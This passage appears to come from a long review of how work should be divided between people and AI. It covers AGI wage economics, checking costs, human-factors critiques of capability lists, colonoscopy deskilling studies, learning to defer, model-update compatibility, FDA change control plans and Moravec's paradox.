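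Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce as much as they did then. If the AGI economy had been paying them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. The proof covers only total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land, for example, and would have to outbid data centre owners for it.

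Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the world is already partly automated, so his result does not show that workers would be better off than they are now. When earlier machines took over workers' most expert tasks, wages tended to fall. Restrepo also assumes that everyone earns exactly what they add to output, and the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change that.

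*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives a more pessimistic forecast based on the scarcity of inputs other than computing. It starts from a standard formula for output, *Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ, which falls as *L* grows. If AGI can replace any worker, running more of it has the same effect as adding workers. With *a* at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut the wage to a tenth, unless capital or technology grew too.

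Barnett accepts that they probably would grow, but land doesn't. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the formula, multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand halves the wage unless technology doubles. Historically, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to live, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AGI would remove that floor if it needed less energy than a person to do the same work. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

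Those odds are much more specific than the argument behind them. Barnett thinks technology cannot keep wages up for ever mainly because it must eventually reach physical limits, since growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. That does not show that the limits will matter within a century. The argument is stronger on the narrower point that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage. Both sides gain from trading, but the gain may not be enough to buy food. Low wages need not mean poverty, however, because people could also live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

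*Why I'm worried about job loss*, a LessWrong post replying to the essayist David Oks, makes a similar point about the near future. It accepts that some human work will stay valuable, but objects that this doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. Its example is international trade, which the theory was developed to explain. As manufacturing moved towards China, output grew and consumers gained, but many displaced workers in the American Midwest went into long-term decline.

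Simon Lermen's post *Comparative advantage and AI* goes further and denies that a far more powerful party would have to trade. As one commenter put it, the theorem compares trading with being left alone. It does not rule out that the stronger side could do better by taking what it wants. Lermen notes that people don't trade with ants. Another commenter replied that the obstacle is the inability to make an agreement, rather than the difference in strength, since people would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in return for not biting. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) also rejects the idea that ants have nothing people want.

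If that reply is right, the trade doesn't happen because handing over work is extremely difficult. People and language models can at least give each other instructions, so the comparison with ants exaggerates that difficulty for present systems. But the reply does not rebut Lermen's main objection, because robbing someone can still be profitable even when you are able to trade with them.

### Expert attention in a single workplace

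A designer dividing the work of one firm can ignore most of this dispute, because the firm has little influence over wages or the price of computing. At $6 for a machine-hour and, say, $60 for a lawyer's hour, an interview costs 50 cents if the machine does it and $30 if the lawyer does. If the machine interviews as well as the lawyer, the firm has no financial reason to hire a lawyer for interviews, and Smith's argument about the whole economy does not give it one.

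The firm may be short of attention from the experts it already has. Now suppose a lawyer must check everything the machine produces, and the times are as follows.

| Work | Lawyer does it | Lawyer checks the machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Client interview | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

The division of work that was best when machine time was scarce is now bad. A lawyer who did all 16 interviews would spend all eight hours of the day on them and have no time to check contracts. If the machine does the interviews, the lawyer can check all 16 in 160 minutes and use the remaining 320 minutes to check 160 contracts. But if checking an interview meant listening to a 40-minute recording, it would be quicker for the lawyer to interview the client in person. The designer therefore has to measure how many minutes of expert time each arrangement takes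 per acceptable result, including briefing, checking and correction.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a model on this basis that counts only human time. A person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it. Each attempt takes the person time to prompt and check, and the person repeats it until it succeeds. If one attempt takes 4 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, the step takes 4/0.9, or about 4.4, minutes on average. Their example has three steps in sequence. They give no unit of time, so the table treats the figures as minutes.

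| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But the person could also let AI run all three and check only the final output. AI gets all three steps right only about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so it needs nearly four attempts on average. At 4 minutes each, those attempts take 15.6 minutes, less than half as long. AI ends up doing the second step, even though it usually fails at it, because giving that step to a person would add a handover and another check.

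This result relies on two assumptions that a designer would have to test. The first is that checking the final output reveals a mistake made two steps earlier, but a misread contract clause can lead to a well-written summary that looks correct. The second is that each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others, whereas AI may fail on the same contracts every time.

Demirer and colleagues also compared the model with data on which tasks people have Claude do. They took the order of steps in business processes from practitioners' descriptions, and had a language model generate the order for a wider range of occupations. Steps done by AI were next to one another more often than expected by chance. The same kind of step was also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI did the neighbouring steps. These correlations fit the model, but they may also arise because people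 keep using a chatbot they already have open.

The order of the steps can decide whether AI is worth using. In another of their examples, a workflow has four steps. Two take 8 minutes each by hand, and AI succeeds at them 70% of the time, with 6 minutes of checking per attempt. The other two are harder for AI and are like the second step in the table. If the easier and harder steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the two steps that are easier for AI come first, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A designer who can rearrange the work should try that before deciding who does each step.

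## The view that ability is the wrong basis for dividing work

The law firm's best division of work depended on a lawyer being able to check a machine's contract review in 2 minutes. But a lawyer who no longer reviews contracts may get slower at checking the machine's reviews or miss more mistakes, so the division could invalidate the estimate it was based on. Some human-factors researchers have argued since the 1960s that better estimates cannot solve this problem. They think designers should ask how people and machines can do a task together instead of which is better at it.

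### People described in machine terms

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan, who worked on the SAGE air-defence system for the RAND Corporation, argued against dividing work by comparing people's abilities with those of machines. *The State of Human-Centredness in AI and automation* (2021), a blog post, reproduces the main passages. Such a comparison describes both in the same terms, such as speed and accuracy, and those terms suit machines. Jordan argued that to the extent such a description fits a person, a machine can replace that person. He cited a 1954 paper on control systems which concluded that, mathematically speaking, man is "best when doing least". Taken literally, this means people should do nothing, which amounts to designing them out of the system. Jordan thought this conclusion both inescapable and ridiculous, and he blamed the comparison for it.

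He proposed that people and machines should complement each other by sharing the activities that make up a task. When a car with parking assistance steers while the driver works the pedals, for example, it makes little sense to ask which of them is better at parking. (Jordan's "complementary" describes this sharing, not the stricter standard of complementarity.)

Jordan's argument had a gap, because people can compare two things without knowing how to build either. For example, they can use a stopwatch to show that a horse is faster than a runner, but they can't use the times to build a horse. Machine learning has narrowed that gap. To compare a radiologist with a machine, a hospital needs scans with known diagnoses and a way to score the answers. With enough of these scans, a developer can use the same scoring to train a model to do what the radiologist does in the test.

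But machine learning has also made Jordan's conclusion less ridiculous. Waymo's taxis already carry passengers without a driver. If a machine can do the whole job, anyone who wants to keep a person in it needs a further reason.

### Strengths that change with the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the phrases that "MABA-MABA" abbreviates. They deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that a designer could therefore swap one for the other without changing the rest of the work. Automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would therefore replace "who does what" with the question "How do we make them get along together?"

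Suppose a translation agency finds that a language model translates better than its staff, and has the staff correct the model's drafts. Their job now depends on noticing mistranslations in sentences that read well. The agency compared how well people and the model translate, so it doesn't know how well its staff can catch these errors.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same shift from producing output to evaluating it, often with little information about the context. Generative AI tools can also produce more than people have time to evaluate properly. Older automation also turned operators into supervisors, but a trained model's mistakes can be harder to see. A writer can see at once that a word-list spell checker is wrong to underline a correct surname, but nothing in a fluent mistranslation shows that it is wrong.

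This is a good objection to comparing people and machines only at the old job, but a weaker one to comparing abilities at all. The agency could test its translators on correcting drafts with known errors, and some human limits, such as reaction time, hardly change with the job.

### The Un-Fitts list

Hoffman, Feltovich, Woods and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, proposed an alternative known as the Un-Fitts list. It pairs each limit of machines with something people must do for the machine, rather than assigning functions. It describes several of these limits as "ontology-limited", meaning that a machine can register only the distinctions its designers built into its categories. For example, a clinic's booking program cannot allow for a patient's fear of needles if it has fields only for name, date and doctor.

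| Limit of machines in 2002 | What machines need people to do | Language models now |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity to context | Keep them aligned to the context | Often sensitive to context in their input, but they lack the rest |
| Low sensitivity to change and anomalies | Keep them stable as the world varies | Can point out oddities nobody listed, but only in their input |
| Low adaptability to change | Repair their categories | Can adapt within a conversation; lasting change needs saved notes or retraining |
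| No awareness that their model of the world is itself in the world | Keep the model aligned with the world | Can explain the idea, but may still act on an outdated picture |

In the other half of the list, people are sensitive to context and change, and adapt according to their goals. Yet they build machines to help them stay informed, correct their perceptions, respond to change and turn their models of the world into computations.

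The claim about context no longer holds as written. If a patient writes, "My husband's funeral is on Tuesday, can I move my appointment?", a language model can suggest another day and offer condolences without being retrained, even though nobody created a field for funerals. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, still argues that machines cannot sense human context because they work from locally stored data, and that neural networks train too slowly to adapt in real time. Its argument is stronger for context that nobody has written down, such as a receptionist's knowledge that this patient always says she is fine when she isn't.

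The last row of the table is harder to test. A navigation app's map is a model of the roads, but it also affects them. For example, the app can make a quiet street busy by sending thousands of drivers down it. A language model can explain this when asked, but an agent planning routes may still not check whether its own advice caused a traffic jam.

The Un-Fitts list was meant to replace comparisons of ability, but "low sensitivity to context" is also a claim about ability and can become outdated. Similar gaps have closed quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people but were hard for AI. In 2023 people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%, but AI agents have since improved substantially. The list's pairing of limits with needs has lasted better. If the clinic moves, a person or a record still has to supply the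 new address. But if an automatic feed can do that, the clinic no longer needs to employ a person for it.

### When one request covers the whole task

Designers often divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They can then automate each stage to a different degree. In air traffic control, for example, radar can locate the aircraft and software can predict a collision, while a controller chooses a new course and a pilot flies it.

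Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to deal with a rent increase. The chatbot can look up the rules, work out whether the increase is legal, decide that the tenant should object, and write a letter that the tenant only has to send.

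Pak and colleagues point out that earlier research on automation studied trained operators in limited fields. It found a "lumberjack effect", so called because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI, most without comparable training and for almost any subject. Pak and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect is the same, stronger or different for these users.

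If one request covers all four stages, a designer has little left to divide. But before the first stage the tenant had to decide that the rent was worth disputing, and the tenant can check the letter after the last. The tenant could also ask only for the rules and decide alone what to do. Generative AI has therefore moved much of function allocation from the designer to the user, who may divide the work differently with each request. A capability list does little to help the tenant, who may never have seen one and may not know enough housing law to judge the letter.

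### Reasons for a human role that do not depend on doing it better

When a model can do the whole task well, the reason for keeping a person has to be something other than ability. Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation* lists human values, ethical issues and people's wish to do the work among the things to consider when dividing it. Jordan also wanted jobs to be satisfying in themselves, which he thought required skill, meaning and real responsibility.

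Accountability is one reason not to divide work by ability alone, since a physician remains liable for a diagnosis even if a machine is more accurate. But accountability justifies giving a person a role only if the role carries real responsibility, and an official who has to approve hundreds of benefit decisions an hour does not have that.

Authority to set goals does not depend on superior ability. Patients may refuse an operation that every surgeon would recommend, because the body is theirs. They would keep that right even if a machine could predict more accurately than they could which choice they would regret.

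Keeping a person in practice is a different kind of reason to give them a task, because it concerns what they may have to do later. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the usual approach to automating industrial plants, which leaves operators to take over in abnormal conditions after the machine has removed much of their practice. The 1951 plan by Fitts and his co-authors had already warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control. According to research cited by Margondai and colleagues, pilots' manual skills have largely survived automation, but their thinking skills, such as keeping track of the situation and diagnosing failures, have suffered.

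### Detection rates in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of such a loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards the date determined whether it was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

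The doctors may have been more rushed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. A quicker inspection could miss adenomas even if the doctor had lost no skill. Zhou also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients still affected the result after statistical adjustment.

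Another of the study's figures is consistent with these objections. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before it was introduced. Something that affected every examination, such as the heavier workload, could explain this, although loss of skill could also have contributed.

Margondai and colleagues find real skill loss hard to reconcile with doctors detecting as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. But advanced adenomas are uncommon, and the margin of error is wide enough that detection could have fallen by almost half.

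A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors did better with the AI, but their results afterwards were not clearly different from those before it.

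The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian researchers measured unaided performance after the AI was no longer in use, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for one whose AI fails for a day, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, because it did not improve their results.

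*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. The evidence justifies measuring unaided skill, but it is too weak to predict how much of that skill a hospital would lose.

Some loss of skill may also be acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they are paying more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice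 with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

### Who does what

A hospital that accepts all these reasons still has to decide who does what, the question that de Winter and Dodou thought such theories leave open. *Function allocation in complex systems* therefore defends function allocation as an explicit, early stage of design. It recommends involving several stakeholder groups, using evidence, discussing the choices in terms of risk and revising them repeatedly.

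Even if people and machines share activities, as Jordan advises, someone still has to decide who does each part, such as whether the driver or the car will steer. In colonoscopy, the AI could mark growths while the doctor is looking or only after the doctor has finished a first look, and either the AI or the doctor could judge which growths are harmless enough to leave in place. Telling the hospital to make the doctor and the AI "get along together" does not settle either choice.

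The hospital could try both marking growths immediately and waiting, and compare how many adenomas are found. This would test the ability of the doctor and the AI together. Accountability might be a reason to leave the decision about harmless growths to the doctor, whatever the test showed. The hospital would also have to choose how often to switch the AI off so that doctors can practice, which depends on how quickly they lose the skill and how often they are likely to need it.

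## The view that the division must be redrawn at every release

Suppose the hospital ran its trial and found that doctors did best when they looked first and the AI marked growths only afterward. That result would hold for the version of the AI in the trial. If the maker then released a version that spotted smaller growths but raised more false alarms, the hospital would have to run the trial again to learn whether looking first still helped.

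On this view, designers have to base function allocation on measurement and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. They test how well particular people and a particular model perform under a given division of work, and the result applies only to that release of the product in that workplace. An updated capability list, by contrast, compares people with machines in general.

### Shifting work during operation

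Human-factors researchers have long studied another kind of reallocation, called dynamic function allocation, in which work moves between the person and the machine while the system is running. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2024) write in *Intuitive interaction flow* that it gradually replaced the Fitts list, which critics thought too rigid for changing conditions. In the early versions, the machine stepped in when the operator could no longer process information fast enough. For example, an air traffic controller might do everything by hand when there are five aircraft, but let software take over the routine messages when there are twenty.

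To do this, the system must detect when the operator is overloaded. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, estimates mental workload by combining physiological and behavioural data, and uses the estimate to trigger assistance. Rauffet treats this online adaptation separately from offline design, which happens before anyone uses the system.

A new release should be handled in offline design. When air traffic increases, the demands on the controller and the software change but their abilities stay the same, so designers can choose and test the switching rule in advance. A new version of the software changes the abilities that the rule depends on. If it writes clearer messages but more often addresses them to the wrong aircraft, twenty aircraft may no longer be the right point to switch.

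### Learning when to hand over a case

Machine-learning researchers have a precise way to draw the line from measurements, called learning to defer. It is a form of routing, since a rule sends each case either to the model or to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out what the best rule is and how to train a model to follow it. For a hospital that reads chest X-rays, the rule works like this:

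1. Collect past X-rays for which the hospital knows both the correct diagnosis and the diagnosis its radiologist gave.
2. Use them to estimate, for a new X-ray, the chance that the model's most likely diagnosis is right and the chance that the radiologist would be right.
3. Express the cost of asking the radiologist as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000 and the radiologist's time costs £40, the fraction is 0.04.
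4. Hand over the X-ray if the radiologist's chance of being right, less that fraction, is higher than the model's.

In symbols, with *x* for the case and *c*(*x*) for the cost of asking, the hospital defers to the radiologist when

P(expert is right | *x*) − *c*(*x*) > P(model is right | *x*).

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right about one X-ray and the radiologist has a 96% chance. Subtracting 4 points from the radiologist's figure for the cost leaves 92%, which is still higher than the model's, so the radiologist should read it. On a second X-ray, the model has a 97% chance and the radiologist 98%. The same subtraction lowers the radiologist's figure to 94%, so the model should decide. A capability list would give both X-rays to the radiologist, who is more accurate on both.

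The line moves when any of these numbers changes. If a new release raises the model's chance on the first X-ray from 90% to 93%, the model should keep that one too, even though the radiologist is as accurate as before. The model should also keep it if its own chance stays at 90% but the radiologist, who now reads fewer X-rays, slips from 96% to 93%. A new radiologist needs new estimates, because the old ones came from a sample of another radiologist's decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to experts who vary over time.

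Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the rule for deferring to the expert afterwards. In their illustration, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The model is simple and can separate the possible answers only with a straight line. If it is trained on all the cases before the rule is added, it has to fit one line to both groups and will probably fit neither well. Training it together with the rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. In practice, they treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and reward that answer during training when the expert got the case right.

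This makes better use of a limited model, but it also makes the model depend on a particular expert. A model that has learned to leave one group of cases to a certain radiologist may handle those cases poorly after the radiologist retires. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with simulated experts, so their tests did not show what happens when an expert retires or gets out of practice.

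Estimates of the radiologist's performance are harder to keep current than estimates of the model's. When a new model arrives, the hospital can run it on stored X-rays overnight. But once the rule is in use, the radiologist reads only the X-rays that the model passes on, so the hospital stops learning how well the radiologist would do on the rest. To find out, it would have to send the radiologist a random sample of those X-rays and pay for readings that are unnecessary under the rule.

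### A better model and a worse team

In many workplaces, a person sees the model's answer on every case and decides whether to accept it. That person therefore decides which cases to leave to the model, based on experience of where it tends to go wrong. A new release of the model can make that experience obsolete.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for those patients.

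To test whether this harms a team, they built an online game in which crowdsourced workers judged whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers, 80% of which were right. Workers could accept an answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that worked out the correct answer, but gain nothing. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever the object was blue and square.

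Each game had 150 objects, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update introduced no new kinds of error (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and their teams did better than teams with no update. For others the update brought new errors, and their teams did worse than teams with no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate. Their scores dropped after the update, then levelled off as the workers learned the new pattern.

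The game is artificial in that Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that workers could discover, which a language model's errors seldom do. The problem could therefore be smaller outside the game, because users who never learned where the old model failed have less to unlearn. But for the same reason, users who did learn may take much longer to learn where the new model fails.

New errors of this kind are common when developers retrain a model in the ordinary way. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better overall, but it was right in only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first model had got right.

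To see how the harm arises, suppose a user reviews 1,000 of a model's answers and never overturns a correct one. The old model makes 100 errors of a kind the user knows well. The new model makes fewer errors, but of unfamiliar kinds.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 100 | 70 |
| Errors the user catches | 80 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 60 |
| Correct answers from the team | 980 | 940 |

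The better model makes a worse team because the user cannot recognise the errors that remain. Someone who tested only the models would have seen accuracy rise from 90% to 93% and recommended the update. Counting the new errors would not have given much warning either. Even if the old model had been right on all 70 cases that the new one gets wrong, the new model would have kept 830 of the old model's 900 correct answers, or 92%, a far larger share than any model kept in Bansal and colleagues' tests.

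If the user eventually learned to catch four-fifths of the new errors, as with the old ones, the team would get 986 of every 1,000 cases right, and the update would be worth having. But if learning took 1,000 cases, the team would make 40 extra errors in that time and only 6 fewer per 1,000 cases afterwards. It would need nearly 7,000 more cases to make up for the extra errors, and it never would if another release with unfamiliar errors came before then.

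Developers can reduce the problem during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for each error on an example that the old model had got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a strong one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy when updates are adapted to each user. A firm that rents a general-purpose model can do neither, because only the developer controls the training.

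### How medical regulators handle updates

Medical device regulators have had to decide how to treat the evidence for a product when the product changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, and that significant changes generally need a new submission. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation.

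Since 2023, the agency has also authorised some devices together with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make certain updates without a new submission. As FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains, the plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and installing them, including the results that an update has to achieve.
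- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The manufacturer can release a change that is in the plan and passes the tests, but will probably need a new authorisation for any other change. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

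These plans settle in advance what to measure and what result is good enough, so the manufacturer can't choose a convenient test after seeing how the new version performs. They suit small, foreseeable changes. As *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out, a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model. But an office that moves to the next release of a language model replaces the whole model.

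Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168 (16.7%), in a sample from 2024.

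The manufacturer of Fibresolve published its re-test of the software in July 2026. Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 if those are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, against 86.6%. The plan required version 2 to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure, and it passed.

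The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that version 2 was right on eight of the other ten and version 1 was right on the remaining two. Version 2 therefore kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct answers, probably in part because it contains version 1 as a component. A doctor who had learned where version 1 went wrong would have little to relearn.

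But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the two versions without testing doctors using either. As the example of the 1,000 cases shows, this omits the comparison that matters for most updates. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that hospitals cannot assume evidence for one version supports a modified one, and recommends that they validate systems locally and train clinicians. Published accounts of an organisation re-testing its people and a new model together are hard to find, in medicine or elsewhere.

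The FDA recommends labelling which explains that an update may change how the device performs, what inputs it needs or how to use it. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 74% of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Most of those relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, and only a third used a notice in the software. A doctor who does not reread the instructions may never find out that the version has changed.

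### What it costs to keep measuring

Testing a team takes far more work than testing a model, so an organisation under pressure will be tempted to test the model alone. Suppose a team's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, as in the worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers need about 375 cases for each version. At five minutes a case, that is about 31 hours of a reviewer's time per version. Detecting a fall from 98% to 97% takes about 3,800 cases per version, or eight working weeks. Somebody also has to establish the right answer to every case, and reviewers should not see a case twice, because they may remember it.

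After an update, people have to learn how the new model behaves. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users can always solve this problem, because developers may release updates too often, an update can change a model's errors in many places at once, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand. Showing the model's confidence in each answer could help users decide what to check, but only if that confidence is well calibrated.

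Redrawing the division also changes people's jobs, and it is easier to hand work to a model than to return it to people. A translation agency can hand all its first drafts to a model in an afternoon. If a later release is worse at contracts, the agency may want its translators to draft those again, but by then some will be out of practice and others will have left, so the change may be permanent.

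This works only if the organisation knows when to measure. A vendor that hosts a language model can change the model or its hidden instructions without renaming the product. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, usually for a limited time. Otherwise, a customer can run the same few hundred test cases every week and investigate if the results shift. These tests would detect a change in the model, but they can't show how users are coping with it.

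Performance can also fall without a release, because the cases change. A model that reads X-rays may do worse after the hospital buys a new scanner. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because no one has to report it. A release is a good reason to measure performance again, but an organisation that measures only then will miss some changes.

### The case for stable roles

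One reply is that organisations should give people stable roles, with more time or checking than the current model requires, and accept that the division will rarely be the best possible. Such a division may do better over several releases than one redrawn to be ideal for each model.

To test this, suppose the worked example includes a second user who ignores the model's known weak spots, checks every answer with the same care, and catches 60% of errors of any kind. This takes longer than checking only the suspicious cases, and that extra time is the slack.

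| Correct answers in 1,000 | Old model | New model, at first | New model, once familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| User relies on knowing the model's weak spots | 980 | 940 | 986 |
| User checks everything with equal care | 960 | 972 | 972 |

The first user does better with a familiar model, and the second does better just after an update. For the second user, every improvement in the model also improves the team. If releases come so quickly that the first user is nearly always relearning, the second user's slower method is more accurate. If the model stays the same for a year, that method is both slower and less accurate.

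Trust is another argument for stability. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) simulated a team of agents finding their way through a maze, and scored each one's capability, predictability and integrity. They argue that if the others do not trust the most suitable teammate for a function, it might be better to choose the next most suitable. For the same reason, an old release whose faults everyone knows could be preferable to a stronger new one. The simulation included no people, so it illustrates this argument but is not evidence for it.

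*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, draws on aviation to recommend that AI have a well-defined supporting role while a person stays in charge and responsible. Everyone then knows who is accountable, even for tasks the machine does more accurately. Accountability would be harder to keep clear if roles changed with each release.

But measurement is still needed when roles are stable. The second user's 60% is also an estimate, and it could fall if a new model's errors were harder to see. An organisation can measure at every release and change people's jobs much less often. It could decide beforehand, as in a change control plan, which results would justify a change, and set the threshold high enough to make relearning worthwhile. For example, a clinic might keep its division as long as the team stayed above 96%, and return to the previous version if the team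 fell below that.

Slack also becomes harder to justify as models improve. If a later release made 5 errors in 1,000 cases, the user who checks everything would catch 3 of them in the same hours it once took to catch 60.

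## Moravec's paradox as a guide to what machines find hard

Re-testing people and models at every release is slow and expensive. Designers could skip much of it if they could predict from the kind of task whether people or models would do it better. The best-known rule for predicting this is Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. He observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. If this pattern holds in general, a hotel can predict without testing any machine that machines will take over its accounts long before they clean its rooms.

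Two other AI researchers described the same pattern. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. They notice the effort of long division but not the effort of recognising a friend. Rodney Brooks thought early AI researchers chose the wrong problems because they equated intelligence with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and proving theorems. They overlooked what a four-year-old does without trying, such as telling a cup from a chair.

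### Old skills and unstated knowledge

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, which makes it seem harder than it is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chess, arguing that humans in general play badly and that a champion is good only compared with other humans.

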